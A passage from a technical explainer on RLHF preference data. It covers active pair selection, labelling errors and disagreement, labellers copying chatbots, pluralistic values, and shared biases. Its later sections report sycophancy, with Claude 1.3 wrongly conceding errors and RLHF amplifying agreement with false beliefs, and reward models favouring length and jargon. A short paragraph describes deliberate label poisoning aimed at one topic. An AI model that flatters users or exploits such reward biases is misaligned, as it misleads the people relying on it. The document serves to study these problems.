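Melikidze and colleagues report equal or better results from as little as one-sixth of the labels for policies trained with DPO. With these policies, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB beat 60,000 chosen by random selection, the UltraFeedback recipe or the bandit rules. Reward models needed about 40,000 pairs to match training on the full dataset without active selection, a saving of only a third.

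How much money this saves depends on the price of a label. Needing 10,000 labels instead of 60,000 saves $50,000 at a dollar per human comparison, but only $500 at a cent per AI label. In both cases the team has to generate more text: 30 responses to each of 10,000 prompts make 300,000 responses, while random selection needs 120,000 for its 60,000 pairs. The experiment saved no labelling, because the judge scored every response in advance so that the team could apply each selection rule afterwards.

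The policy results held on three other collections of 80,000 to 272,000 prompts, where DRTS and DeltaUCB gained between 8.8 and 11.4 points and random selection gained 3.3 to 5.2. The results for reward models again differed. On prompts from Skywork, a collection made for training reward models, the original pairs gave a gain of 37.7 points and the new rules at most 26.2.

Changing the training algorithm had a larger effect. The team retrained on the UltraFeedback prompts with IPO, which maximises the win rate against a fixed policy, and with SimPO, which scores a response by its average log-probability per token and needs no reference model.

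| Rule | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | +4.6 | +12.3 | +16.6 |
| UltraFeedback | +3.6 | +13.5 | +18.1 |
| DeltaQwen | +13.7 | +9.8 | +14.5 |
| InfoMax | +1.6 | −26.4 | +1.3 |
| DRTS | +12.7 | +15.8 | +18.1 |
| DeltaUCB | +12.0 | +12.6 | +17.5 |

With DPO, DeltaQwen looks like the best dataset in the table and random selection one of the worst. With SimPO, random selection is ahead of DeltaQwen and only 1.5 points behind DRTS, which is about the normal variation between SimPO runs. Random pairs with SimPO also scored higher than any selection rule did with DPO, although most of that gain came from AlpacaEval 2. DRTS is the safest choice across the three algorithms, but a team using SimPO would gain little from it unless the team could label only a small dataset. DRTS would help more in that case because random selection needed many more pairs to reach its best results.

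### Ten times fewer choices at Google DeepMind

Melikidze and colleagues built a complete dataset before training any policy on it. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) tested training the policy while the labels come in. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model under four schemes, on up to 200,000 prompts with one comparison each.

| Scheme | Source of responses | When the models learn | Choice of pair |
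|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting model | After all the labels are in | Random |
| Periodic | Most recent policy | From scratch after every 25,600 choices | Random |
| Online | Current policy | After every 64 choices | Random two of 16 |
| Uncertainty-guided | Current policy | After every 64 choices | Most uncertain two of 16 |

All four schemes use a reward model. The team also tried updating the policy online without one, as online DPO does, but could not get competitive results.

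Online training often improves a policy for a while and then ruins it. The team's version of REINFORCE changes a response's probability in proportion to a signal, which is the response's predicted chance of beating another response, minus one half. To prevent the later decline, the researchers add a small positive constant, called an affirmative nudge, to this signal. With a nudge of 0.02, a response with a 70% chance of winning gets a signal of 0.22 instead of 0.20, and one with a 30% chance gets −0.18 instead of −0.20.

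The uncertainty-guided scheme adds an ensemble of 100 small networks to the reward model. It calculates how much their predictions vary for each of the 120 possible pairs and selects the pair with the most variation for labelling. For a prompt to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

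This scheme matched offline training on 200,000 choices while using fewer than 20,000. The measured tenfold gain is larger than the two- to fivefold gains that Asghari and colleagues cite from earlier work, but it combines the effects of online learning, the nudge and the choice of pairs. The fairest test of selection alone is to compare uncertainty-guided pairs with random pairs in the online scheme. Uncertainty-guided selection also did better there, but the paper shows the difference only as curves.

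The thousandfold gain in the paper is an extrapolation. The team fitted a curve to each scheme's win rate after $n$ choices:

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

Under this formula, every tenfold increase in choices shrinks the gap to a 100% win rate by the same factor. Extending the curves suggests that a million choices with the new method would match a billion offline. The offline experiment stopped at 200,000 choices, so the prediction is for 5,000 times as many as were tested, and a small error in the exponent $b$ would change it greatly.

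In these experiments, a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback replaced human raters. It used the Bradley-Terry formula to convert its scores for two answers into a probability, then sampled the preferred answer using that probability. The same simulated rater calculated the win rates on 1,000 prompts kept out of training. If it scores long or confident answers too highly, a policy that learns to exploit this faster will look more efficient.

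Seeking uncertainty worked here even though InfoMax did so badly with DPO, probably because the labels serve a different purpose. DPO trains the policy directly on the labelled pair, whereas Asghari and colleagues use most of the information to improve a reward model, which then scores many other responses. InfoMax's pairs were also good enough for training a reward model. When updating the policy, the DeepMind method adds pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring responses, so it too uses large quality gaps.

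### When random selection does as well

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent benefit from active selection in online DPO. The selection rule first picks the prompts on which the policy's answers are least predictable. It then picks the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward, the score that DPO derives from the policy's own probabilities. The experiments used four models with up to 7 billion parameters and judges ranging from a small, weak reward model to GPT-5. Win rates were about the same as with random pairs, but each round of selection and training took 20 times as long.

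Active selection did help where training was unstable. When Gemma 2B was trained for harmlessness with one of the judges, runs with random pairs lost an average of 9.6 points on general benchmarks because some of them collapsed, while runs with active selection lost none. High win rates could hide such losses. With the weakest judge, some policies won over 90% of comparisons even though their benchmark accuracy fell by more than 10 points.

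These results don't necessarily contradict the gains from DRTS and DeltaUCB. All of Oh and colleagues' candidates came from the policy in training, so there were probably few large quality gaps between them, while a pool of 30 very different models contains many. They also tested only one selection rule, which had no ensemble to estimate uncertainty. The DeepMind study also used on-policy responses, so its result is harder to reconcile with theirs, but it relied on a separate reward model and a different training algorithm.

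Other studies report smaller gains. Zhang and colleagues add a bonus that steers online DPO towards kinds of comparison that earlier data covered poorly. After three rounds, this raised the win rate on one set of prompts from 72.5% to 74.1%. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, trained a very small reward model on 1,400 comparisons. Choosing pairs by uncertainty raised its accuracy from 56.1% to 59.7% at the best of five settings. They also point out that Christiano and colleagues chose clips by ensemble disagreement in 2017, and that this worsened results on some tasks.

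### What human labellers would change

Cercola and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both used a reward model in place of people. Cercola and colleagues call a full test with human raters an important next step. Simulated raters don't get tired or misread a question, and the DeepMind rater also followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, as the reward model assumes its labels do. People may take longer over the pairs that an uncertainty rule selects and disagree about them more often. Pairs with a large quality gap should be quicker to judge, so the percentage of labels a rule saves could differ considerably from the percentage of money it saves.

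A useful trial would mix actively chosen and random pairs in the same labellers' queues and record how long each comparison takes. It would train one policy on each kind of pair, with equal spending on labels, and have different people compare the policies' outputs. It should also repeat some comparisons to check whether labellers answer less reliably on the actively chosen pairs.

Timing is another obstacle. Collecting 20,000 choices in batches of 64 means updating the models more than 300 times, but under the typical contract Lambert describes, the vendor delivers six weekly batches. Han and colleagues designed their method for this situation, so it chooses all the pairs before any labels arrive, favouring those that should reveal most about the parameters that affect the final policy. In their DPO experiments on film reviews and Anthropic's HH data, it needed fewer labels than common selection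 rules. It can't adjust its choices in response to the labels, but a vendor could deliver all the labels at once.

A team using human labellers also has to decide whom to ask. Choosing comparisons by their responses alone ignores differences between labellers. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) studies how to divide a fixed labelling budget between groups of people with different preferences, so that the model learns enough about each group.

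## Labelling errors and disagreement between labellers

Suppose five people compare the two answers about the South African president, and one marks the Zuma answer as better. She may have clicked the wrong button or copied a chatbot's verdict. She may prefer a two-word answer to a paragraph with a caveat. She may not have cared, and clicked either answer to reach the next task. The dataset records the same label in all four cases, but the developer should treat them differently.

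| Cause | Typical sign | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A slip | The labeller usually gives the other answer when asked again | Collect several labels per pair, or use a loss that allows for errors |
| Careless or automated labelling | The odd labels come from particular people, whatever the pair | Score the labellers and remove the worst |
| A difference of values | Each person repeats the same answer, and similar people often agree | Keep every label, with a record of who gave it |
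| No settled preference | One person's answer changes with the day, the wording or the order | Allow ties, ask a more concrete question, or give the label less weight |

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, call disagreement "noise" when it comes from mistakes or unclear guidelines, and "signal" when the task makes people draw on their own beliefs and experience. The causes can combine. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), which classifies sources of disagreement, points out that different groups of people can read ambiguous text in systematically different ways.

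### What an agreement rate can show

The simplest check is to give two people the same pairs and count how often they agree. If each is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, both are right on 64% of pairs and both are wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%. In general, two labellers who are each right with probability $p$ agree with probability

$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

The formula can also be used to estimate labellers' accuracy from how often they agree. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowd workers about 63% of the time. If both groups were equally accurate, each was right on about three quarters of the pairs, but if the researchers were always right, the workers were right on only about 63%.

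Comparing agreement rates across tasks requires adjusting for chance. The students who compared UltraFeedback answers, for example, agreed 55% to 58% of the time, but they chose among three options instead of two. Statistics such as Krippendorff's alpha rescale agreement so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. On such a scale, 68% agreement between two equally common options is 0.36 and the students' result is about 0.35, so they agreed about as well as two people who each choose correctly between two options 80% of the time.

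Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found similar values in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot answers on five-point scales. Alpha for toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44 within each demographic group they examined. Raters of the same answer differed in 85.3% of cases, but the disagreement is less serious than that sounds, because a 4 and a 5 count as different and three people choosing at random would differ 96% of the time.

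None of these figures reveals why people disagree. Three very different situations produce the same 68%:

| Situation | Two people agree | One person agrees with their earlier answer | 100 people label one pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone prefers the same response but slips 20% of the time | 68% | 68% | About 80 to 20 |
| Nobody slips, but 20% of people prefer the other response | 68% | 100% | About 80 to 20 |
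| Everyone shares a clear preference on 36% of pairs and picks at random on the rest | 68% | 68% | 100 to 0, or about 50 to 50 |

Asking the same labellers again distinguishes careless mistakes from differences in values, provided they don't remember their first answers. Distinguishing careless mistakes from the lack of a preference takes many labels on the same pair. Even HelpSteer3-Preference, which has an unusually large number of labels per pair (three to five, each from a different person), doesn't allow either distinction to be made reliably. High agreement doesn't prove that labels are accurate, because labellers may all misread the guidelines in the same way, as *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks* (2022) warns.

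### What flipped labels do to the reward

Suppose people truly prefer response A to response B 90% of the time, and 20% of the labels are flipped at random. The recorded preference for A is $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 90% preference means a score gap of 2.2 and a 74% preference means a gap of 1.05, so the flips roughly halve the gap that the reward model learns. A still scores higher than B, as it would at any flip rate below 50%.

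A developer could compensate for evenly spread errors by reducing the drift penalty $\beta$, but labellers make more errors on pairs that are harder to judge. Suppose they care equally about accuracy and tone, and would truly prefer the better answer 90% of the time in both cases. They flip 40% of the labels on accuracy, because checking facts is hard, and 5% of the labels on tone. The reward model then learns a gap of 0.32 for accuracy and 1.82 for tone. This gives tone more than five times as much weight as accuracy, and changing $\beta$ can't correct the imbalance.

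A developer who knows the flip rate $\varepsilon$ can build it into the loss. With $\Delta$ as the score gap between the chosen and rejected responses, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(\Delta) + \varepsilon\,\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, a recorded preference of 74% again corresponds to a gap of 2.2. Christiano and colleagues assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, which is equivalent to setting $\varepsilon$ to 0.05 in the same formula, since half of all random answers are right. Overestimating the flip rate can make the data impossible to fit. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.3, the formula can't produce a recorded preference above 70%, so training on the 74% would keep widening the gap.

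### Is 39% of Anthropic's data wrong?

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, estimated the share of wrong labels in five public datasets.

| Dataset | Who labelled it | Labels flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | People | 39.0% |
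| SHP (votes on Reddit comments) | People | 47.8% |

The flags come from Cleanlab, an open-source tool. It compares each label with the prediction of a classifier that did not see that example in training, and flags labels that the prediction confidently contradicts. For instance, suppose answers labelled "good" have an average predicted probability of being good of 70%. Cleanlab uses that average as a threshold, so it flags an answer labelled "bad" if its predicted probability of being good is 85%.

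A flag means that the classifier and the labeller disagree, and the classifier may be wrong. For example, it might rate a fluent answer highly because it missed a false date that the labeller noticed. It will also tend to flag labellers with unusual tastes.

The table suggests another reason for caution, because the three datasets with few flags contain ratings of individual responses, while HH-RLHF and SHP contain comparisons. Pan and colleagues' method evaluates one response at a time, and their count of 321,600 samples for HH-RLHF is about twice the number of comparisons in it. They probably labelled the chosen response in each comparison "good" and the rejected one "bad". An excellent answer that narrowly lost would then be labelled "bad", and Cleanlab could flag it even though the comparison was correct.

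In Anthropic's own check, its researchers disagreed with the workers on about 37% of labels. That figure is close to the 39%, but it includes the researchers' mistakes as well as the workers'. If both groups were equally accurate, the workers' error rate was about 25%.

### Training that leaves out suspicious labels

Pan and colleagues' training method, SelectiveRM, drops the labels that fit worst. It uses optimal transport, the mathematics of moving piles of earth into holes with the least total effort. Here the piles are the labelled answers and the holes are the reward model's predictions. Matching labelled answer $i$ to the prediction for answer $j$ costs

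$$C_{ij} = \|z_i - z_j\|^2 + \ell(r_i, \hat{r}_j)$$

where $z$ is a numerical representation of an answer's meaning, $r_i$ is the recorded label, $\hat{r}_j$ is the predicted score, and $\ell$ measures how badly the two fit. A match is cheap only if the answers are similar in meaning and the label fits the score.

Suppose a labeller marks a dangerous answer as good. This labelled answer matches similar answers poorly because the reward model gives them low scores, and it matches high-scoring answers poorly because they mean something different. Ordinary optimal transport must still match every label. SelectiveRM matches only a fraction, which the team sets to one minus Cleanlab's estimate of the noise. If the estimate is 20%, the method leaves out the fifth that matches worst, updates the reward model on the rest, and then recalculates how well the labels match.

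To test it, the team flipped 20% of the training labels in the three datasets with few flags and left the test labels unchanged. The table compares SelectiveRM with ordinary training and four of the 15 other noise-tolerant methods they tried. The figures are mean squared errors, so lower is better.

| Method | How it handles noise | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
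| Ordinary training | Trusts every label | 0.083 | 0.120 | 0.089 |
| F-correction | Builds estimated flip rates into the loss | 0.080 | 0.117 | 0.083 |
| Co-Teaching | Uses two networks to select examples with a low loss | 0.080 | 0.116 | 0.082 |
| LabelWave | Stops training before the model memorises errors | 0.069 | 0.110 | 0.067 |
| ILDE | Replaces all-or-nothing labels with softer ones | 0.066 | 0.108 | 0.062 |
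| SelectiveRM | Leaves out labels that are expensive to match | 0.063 | 0.107 | 0.057 |

SelectiveRM had the lowest error on all three datasets, but its lead over ILDE was small. It also improved policies trained with the reward models. With Qwen2.5-7B, 74.5% of responses to one set of adversarial prompts were safe, compared with 72.7% under ordinary reward-model training.

The test was easier than real data in one respect. Pan and colleagues criticise earlier methods for assuming that errors are equally likely everywhere, yet they describe flipping labels at fixed rates, one for positive labels and one for negative. They also acknowledge that the method relies on correct labels being more consistent than wrong ones. That assumption can fail when a minority holds a different view. If a fifth of labellers sincerely disagree with the rest about a topic, SelectiveRM would tend to discard their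 labels as errors because they are inconsistent with the majority's.

### Labellers who ask a chatbot

Some crowd workers now give the task to a language model. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on two platforms and looked for signs of chatbot use. It flagged 8% of 50 participants on Prolific, a platform aimed at academic researchers, and 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, a possible sign of coordination. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a finding that 34% of Prolific participants say they use language models for open-ended questions.

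Preference labelling differs from surveys and open-ended questions, so the rates of chatbot use found there may not carry over. Labellers may find it more trouble to paste two long answers into a chatbot than to pick one themselves. But copying is harder to detect in preference labels, because a click has none of the stylistic signs that can reveal copied text. Copying can also make a dataset look better by raising agreement between labellers. If 30% of labellers copy the same chatbot, and the chatbot and all labellers are right 80% of the time, average agreement rises from 68% to 71%.

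Labellers can also adopt a model's opinion without cheating. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 people label themes in transcripts of community discussions, such as reasons for getting vaccinated. Some saw suggestions from GPT-4 or Llama and accepted so many that the distribution of labels changed significantly. The models then scored better when the researchers graded them against those labels. The suggestions made people more confident but not faster. In the vaccine discussions, labellers took 66 to 91 seconds per item with suggestions and 54 without, although some of the extra time went on rating the suggestions. Asking people to check an AI label is therefore a poor way to find out what they would have chosen themselves.

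*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to score labellers when nobody knows the right answers. The developer first has a chatbot label the same response pairs as the labellers, then groups the pairs by the chatbot's label. Within each group, a labeller gains credit when their answer matches another labeller's answer to the same pair, and loses credit when it matches that labeller's answer to a different pair.

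Suppose that, among the pairs for which the chatbot chose response A, two careful people both choose A on 60%, both choose B on 20%, and disagree on the other 20%. They agree on the same pair 80% of the time. Each chooses A 70% of the time, so their answers to different pairs match 58% of the time, and their score is the difference, 0.22. Someone who copies the chatbot always answers A in this group, so they match a careful colleague 70% of the time whether the pairs are the same or different, and their score is zero.

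The team tested the method on 10,461 comparisons of chatbot answers, replacing some real labellers with simulated cheats. Some cheats copied GPT-4, some answered at random, and some nearly always gave the most common answer. A randomly chosen real labeller outscored a randomly chosen cheat 85% of the time, compared with 65% to 70% for older methods. Having the chatbot label half the pairs was usually enough to beat the standard version of the method.

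The method works best if the developer uses the same chatbot as the cheats, since different models' labels can share patterns that another model doesn't capture. It can also fail if a labeller forms an opinion first and then blends it with the chatbot's. An honest person whose taste matches the chatbot's would score close to zero, so a low score is better used as a reason to check someone's work than as a reason to withhold their pay.

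Deliberate poisoning is harder to catch than laziness, because the attacker can choose which labels to corrupt. In a dataset of 100,000 pairs, 500 flipped labels are only 0.5%, but if they all fall among the 600 pairs on one topic, the reward model learns the opposite of what the other labellers preferred on that topic. Pan and colleagues concede that an attacker who makes false labels look consistent could undermine their method. Sensible precautions include limiting how many labels one person can supply on a topic, assigning overlapping work to unconnected people, and checking disagreement by topic as well as overall.

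### When there may be no preference to record

The remedies so far assume that a careful, honest labeller has a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that this is often untrue for questions about values. They draw on a 1964 study of political opinion, which found that people asked the same question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. Many had no opinion but answered anyway, and survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Other people construct a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. The measurement can also be faulty, for example when a labeller misreads the task.

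Part of their evidence comes from PRISM, the source of the South African example. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, had 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, talk to 21 language models and rate the replies on a slider that recorded a score from 1 to 100 without showing the number. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which someone had rated the same exchange more than once and the scores differed by at least 15 points. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The team classified 57% of these cases as non-attitudes and 32% as constructed preferences. In one case of constructed preference, the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54, perhaps because it can seem either balanced or evasive. The percentages apply only to these 44 cases, which were selected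 for inconsistency, and not to PRISM's ratings as a whole.

The other dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful a request is. When the same person rated two wordings of the same request, the ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100 in 16.7% of cases. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores that were 13 points lower on average than those of the more consistent half. Some of that gap may be an artifact of the scale, because a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

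Ghafouri and colleagues argue that better noise models, even with separate error rates for each labeller and item, would not adequately handle the inconsistency. They say a non-attitude should be dropped while a constructed preference still contains some information, and a single noise model would fail to distinguish the two. They also argue that inattention alone does not explain the inconsistencies, which persist among people who pass attention checks and vary with the wording and type of content. They say repeating a small subset of the questions would help, which would limit the cost. Repeating 5% of 20,000 human comparisons would add about $1,000 at a dollar each.

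A stronger objection is that both datasets contain scores, and people are less consistent when they score responses than when they compare them. PRISM's participants also rated up to four replies side by side, so the same plain greeting could have scored 10 beside livelier ones and 100 beside a failed reply. To test preference pairs, researchers would need to show the same person the same two responses again and see whether the choice changes. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choices are probably stable when one response is clearly better, and that nobody yet knows whether filtering by consistency improves a reward model. Their case is strongest for ratings of harm, political neutrality and emotional support.

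### When several answers are acceptable

Labellers can also be sure that more than one answer is acceptable, which a forced choice hides. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that choosing a single winner discards valid answers. For example, the question of when Malaysia became independent can be answered with 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia in its wider form was established. They asked 20 Malaysians to judge AI responses to 107 prompts about Malaysian life. Each prompt had three responses, and three people marked each response as acceptable or not. On 79% of prompts, at least two responses had majority approval.

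That number is less striking given that participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they rated, or 65%. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved responses. The result shows that participants found most of the responses acceptable, but not that different communities supported different responses. Chua and colleagues found no link between accepting more responses and agreeing less with the majority, but 20 participants are too few to rule one out.

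The participants' written reasons are better evidence. On the use of Malay in a private company, for example, all three judges accepted a practical answer about office communication. Two also accepted an answer about the language's place in national identity, because it explained the tension between national identity and practical communication. A forced choice would have recorded one of these answers as worse, though two of the three judges accepted both.

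### How pooling hides minorities

A reward model still gives the losing answer a score, whereas Chua and colleagues' single-winner rule discards that answer outright. Suppose 70% of labellers prefer response A, 30% prefer B, and nobody makes a mistake. The learned score gap is 0.85. If the starting model gives both responses equal probability and $\beta$ is 1, the best policy gives A 2.3 times as often as B, which matches the split among the labellers. If $\beta$ is 0.1, it gives A about 4,800 times as often, and the 30% almost never see the answer they prefer. Taking a majority vote before training removes their preference even earlier, because the dataset then records A as the winner every time.

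Ali and colleagues tested several ways of combining ratings, using seven models and prompts related to gender. They measured how much training reduced the toxicity of the models' answers, as scored by GPT-4o-mini. Keeping every rating reduced it by 0.242, averaging the ratings by 0.229, and taking a majority vote by 0.158. Using only unanimous ratings reduced it by 0.039, but raters were unanimous on only about 15% of answers, so this method left far less training data. A shortage of data can't explain why majority voting did worse than averaging, because both leave one label per answer. The number of points on the rating scale mattered less. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with five points, 0.225 with three, and 0.198 with a yes-or-no scale without neutral ratings.

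These results show that discarding disagreement can waste information, but lower toxicity doesn't mean that the model represents minorities better. Representation depends partly on who rates the answers. In Ali and colleagues' statistical model, men rated the same answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher for emotional awareness than White participants did. Models trained on women's ratings produced slightly less toxic answers than models trained on men's, by 0.035. This effect was much smaller than that of choosing between majority voting and keeping every rating. People in the same group also disagreed a great deal, so adding one person from each group would not capture the range of views.

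People also disagree about whether an AI should share their values. In PRISM's opening survey, participants rated the importance of factuality, fluency and helpfulness at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average, but alignment with their own values averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26. A pooled dataset can therefore represent people's views on factuality quite well and still misrepresent many people's views on abortion or religion. PRISM includes census-based samples for the United States and Britain, but as a whole it leans towards white, Western and educated English speakers.

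In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) generate preference data from an international survey of values that covers 92 countries. They took 100 respondents from each of 20 countries and gave language models each person's background and survey answers. The models wrote everyday dilemmas, each with one response that fits the person's values and one that doesn't, producing about 500,000 preference pairs. To check that the pairs preserved national differences, the team trained a classifier to guess which of five countries a respondent came from. It was right 89% of the time with the original survey answers and 78% with the synthetic pairs, compared with 20% by chance.

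Training a model on PLURAL's preference pairs from one country brought its answers closer to that country's cultural profile, and evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan judged such answers more typical of their countries. However, a language model inferred these preferences from what respondents had told an interviewer about family, work or religion, and the respondents never saw the responses they were recorded as preferring.

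Training a separate model for each country still pools groups within the country that disagree. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of young Malaysians in which 49% supported privileges for Bumiputera (Malays and other indigenous groups) and 48% favoured equal treatment. Among Malay respondents, 73% supported the privileges, while 65% of East Malaysians wanted equal treatment. A single "Malaysian" reward model would have to learn an almost even split, which matches the views of neither Malay respondents nor East Malaysians.

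Other methods try to keep such differences while removing mistakes. *NUTMEG* (2025) uses information about labellers' backgrounds to estimate who is reliable without forcing every group towards the same answer. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) trains a model to match the spread of people's answers instead of the most popular answer. Developers who want to use group differences need to know who gave each label, so PRISM attaches a pseudonymous ID and a detailed profile to every rating.

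## Biases that labellers share

Random errors tend to cancel out as labels accumulate, but extra labels only make a shared bias look like consensus. Suppose a user writes, "Jacob Zuma is still president of South Africa, isn't he?" One response agrees and the other politely corrects the mistake. If each labeller has a 60% chance of choosing the agreeable response, a majority vote among five picks it 68% of the time, and a vote among 101 picks it 98% of the time.

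Training then exaggerates this 60% preference, as it does any majority view. If the starting model is equally likely to produce either response and $\beta$ is 0.1, the optimal policy produces the false one 98% of the time.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that RLHF can make sycophancy more common even with unlimited labels and a reward model that fits them perfectly. Training makes a behaviour more common exactly when the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ is higher among the starting model's responses that show the behaviour than among those that don't, where $r$ is the reward and a smaller $\beta$ means stronger training. With gentle training, this amounts to comparing the two groups' average rewards, but with stronger training, a few extreme rewards can decide the outcome. Suppose every correction receives a reward of 1, while 99% of agreeable responses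 receive 0 and 1% receive 3. With $\beta$ at 1, training makes corrections more common. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the rare high-scoring agreeable responses become so common that corrections almost vanish.

### Length and lists

Labellers have good reason to choose longer answers, which often contain more useful information. But the label doesn't separate the information from the length, and a policy can add length without adding information. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect on three datasets: human comparisons of long answers (WebGPT), answers ranked by votes on the forum Stack Exchange, and synthetic conversations (RLCD).

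| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer response is chosen | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Tokens per answer before RLHF | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| After ordinary RLHF | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| After RLHF on balanced data | – | 148 | 82 |
| After RLHF on augmented data | 139 | 256 | 112 |
| Balanced data: win rate against ordinary RLHF | – | 57% | 44% |
| Augmented data: win rate against ordinary RLHF | 49% | 58% | 44% |

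In the WebGPT data, labellers preferred the longer answer only slightly more often than chance, yet the reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.72 among answers to the same prompt. The model had low confidence in its predictions for most pairs. Most of its confident predictions favoured the longer answer, both when they were correct and when they were wrong. PPO then more than doubled the length of the answers. When Singhal and colleagues compared only answers of similar length, 2% of the reward gain remained.

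They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. The resulting policy beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for ordinary RLHF. AI models judged these comparisons, so their preference for length may have helped. But taking the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48%, even though those answers were longer than the length-trained policy's. Training for length while limiting drift from the starting model apparently made the answers more descriptive too.

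The last rows of the table show two attempts to fix the data. Balancing removes pairs until, for any given difference in length, the longer response wins as often as the shorter one. It worked well on Stack Exchange. On WebGPT, it reduced the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, and on RLCD the scores still followed length almost as closely as before. Augmentation adds pairs that label even the weaker answer to a prompt as better than a good answer to a different prompt. On WebGPT, this made the policy's answers 40% shorter than ordinary RLHF did, with almost no loss in win rate. Subtracting a length penalty from the reward during PPO was less reliable, because the reward failed to improve on two of the three datasets. Ai2's 100-token limit on length differences in the Olmo 3 data is simpler than balancing, but it doesn't remove any preference for length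 within that limit.

Later work isolates one feature at a time. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite answers, adding length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness. The model then rewrote them again to remove the feature, so that both versions were model rewrites. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. The reward models' choices conflicted with the human majority in about 40% of pairs overall, and in more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness.

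The reward models had been trained on Skywork, which combines several preference datasets, some of them synthetic. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one response had a list, that response won 65.5% of the time. The equivalent figure for jargon was 54.4%. The reward models may have turned this small preference for jargon into a much stronger one, but their preference for the rewritten lists was about as strong as people's. A preference for lists is a fault only if the lists make answers worse for readers.

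To correct the reward models, the team took pairs in which neither response had the feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected one. The chosen response stayed the same, so the new pairs trained the reward model not to reward the feature. This reduced conflicts with human judgement from 39.4% to 32.5% and left the overall benchmark score almost unchanged. Conflicts fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. They rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. Adding such pairs for a feature that people like can therefore make a reward model less accurate. The team didn't train a policy with the corrected reward models, so the experiment doesn't show how one would behave.

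### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. Labellers may prefer a sycophantic answer because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake and so think the answer is right.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for sycophancy in 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the responses on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. A simple statistical model predicted the human label from those features alone with 71.3% accuracy, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, although truthfulness also helped a response to win. No single feature changed a response's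 chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Training can amplify even an effect of this size, since with $\beta$ at 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, a 56% preference becomes 92%.

All five assistants the team tested were sycophantic. When a user challenged its answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. A hesitant suggestion of a wrong answer lowered Llama 2's accuracy by up to 27%. Newer models had the same problem in 2025, according to *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026). It cites a test of seven model families in which a simple statement of opinion led models to agree with false beliefs 63.7% of the time on average (range 46.6% to 95.1%).

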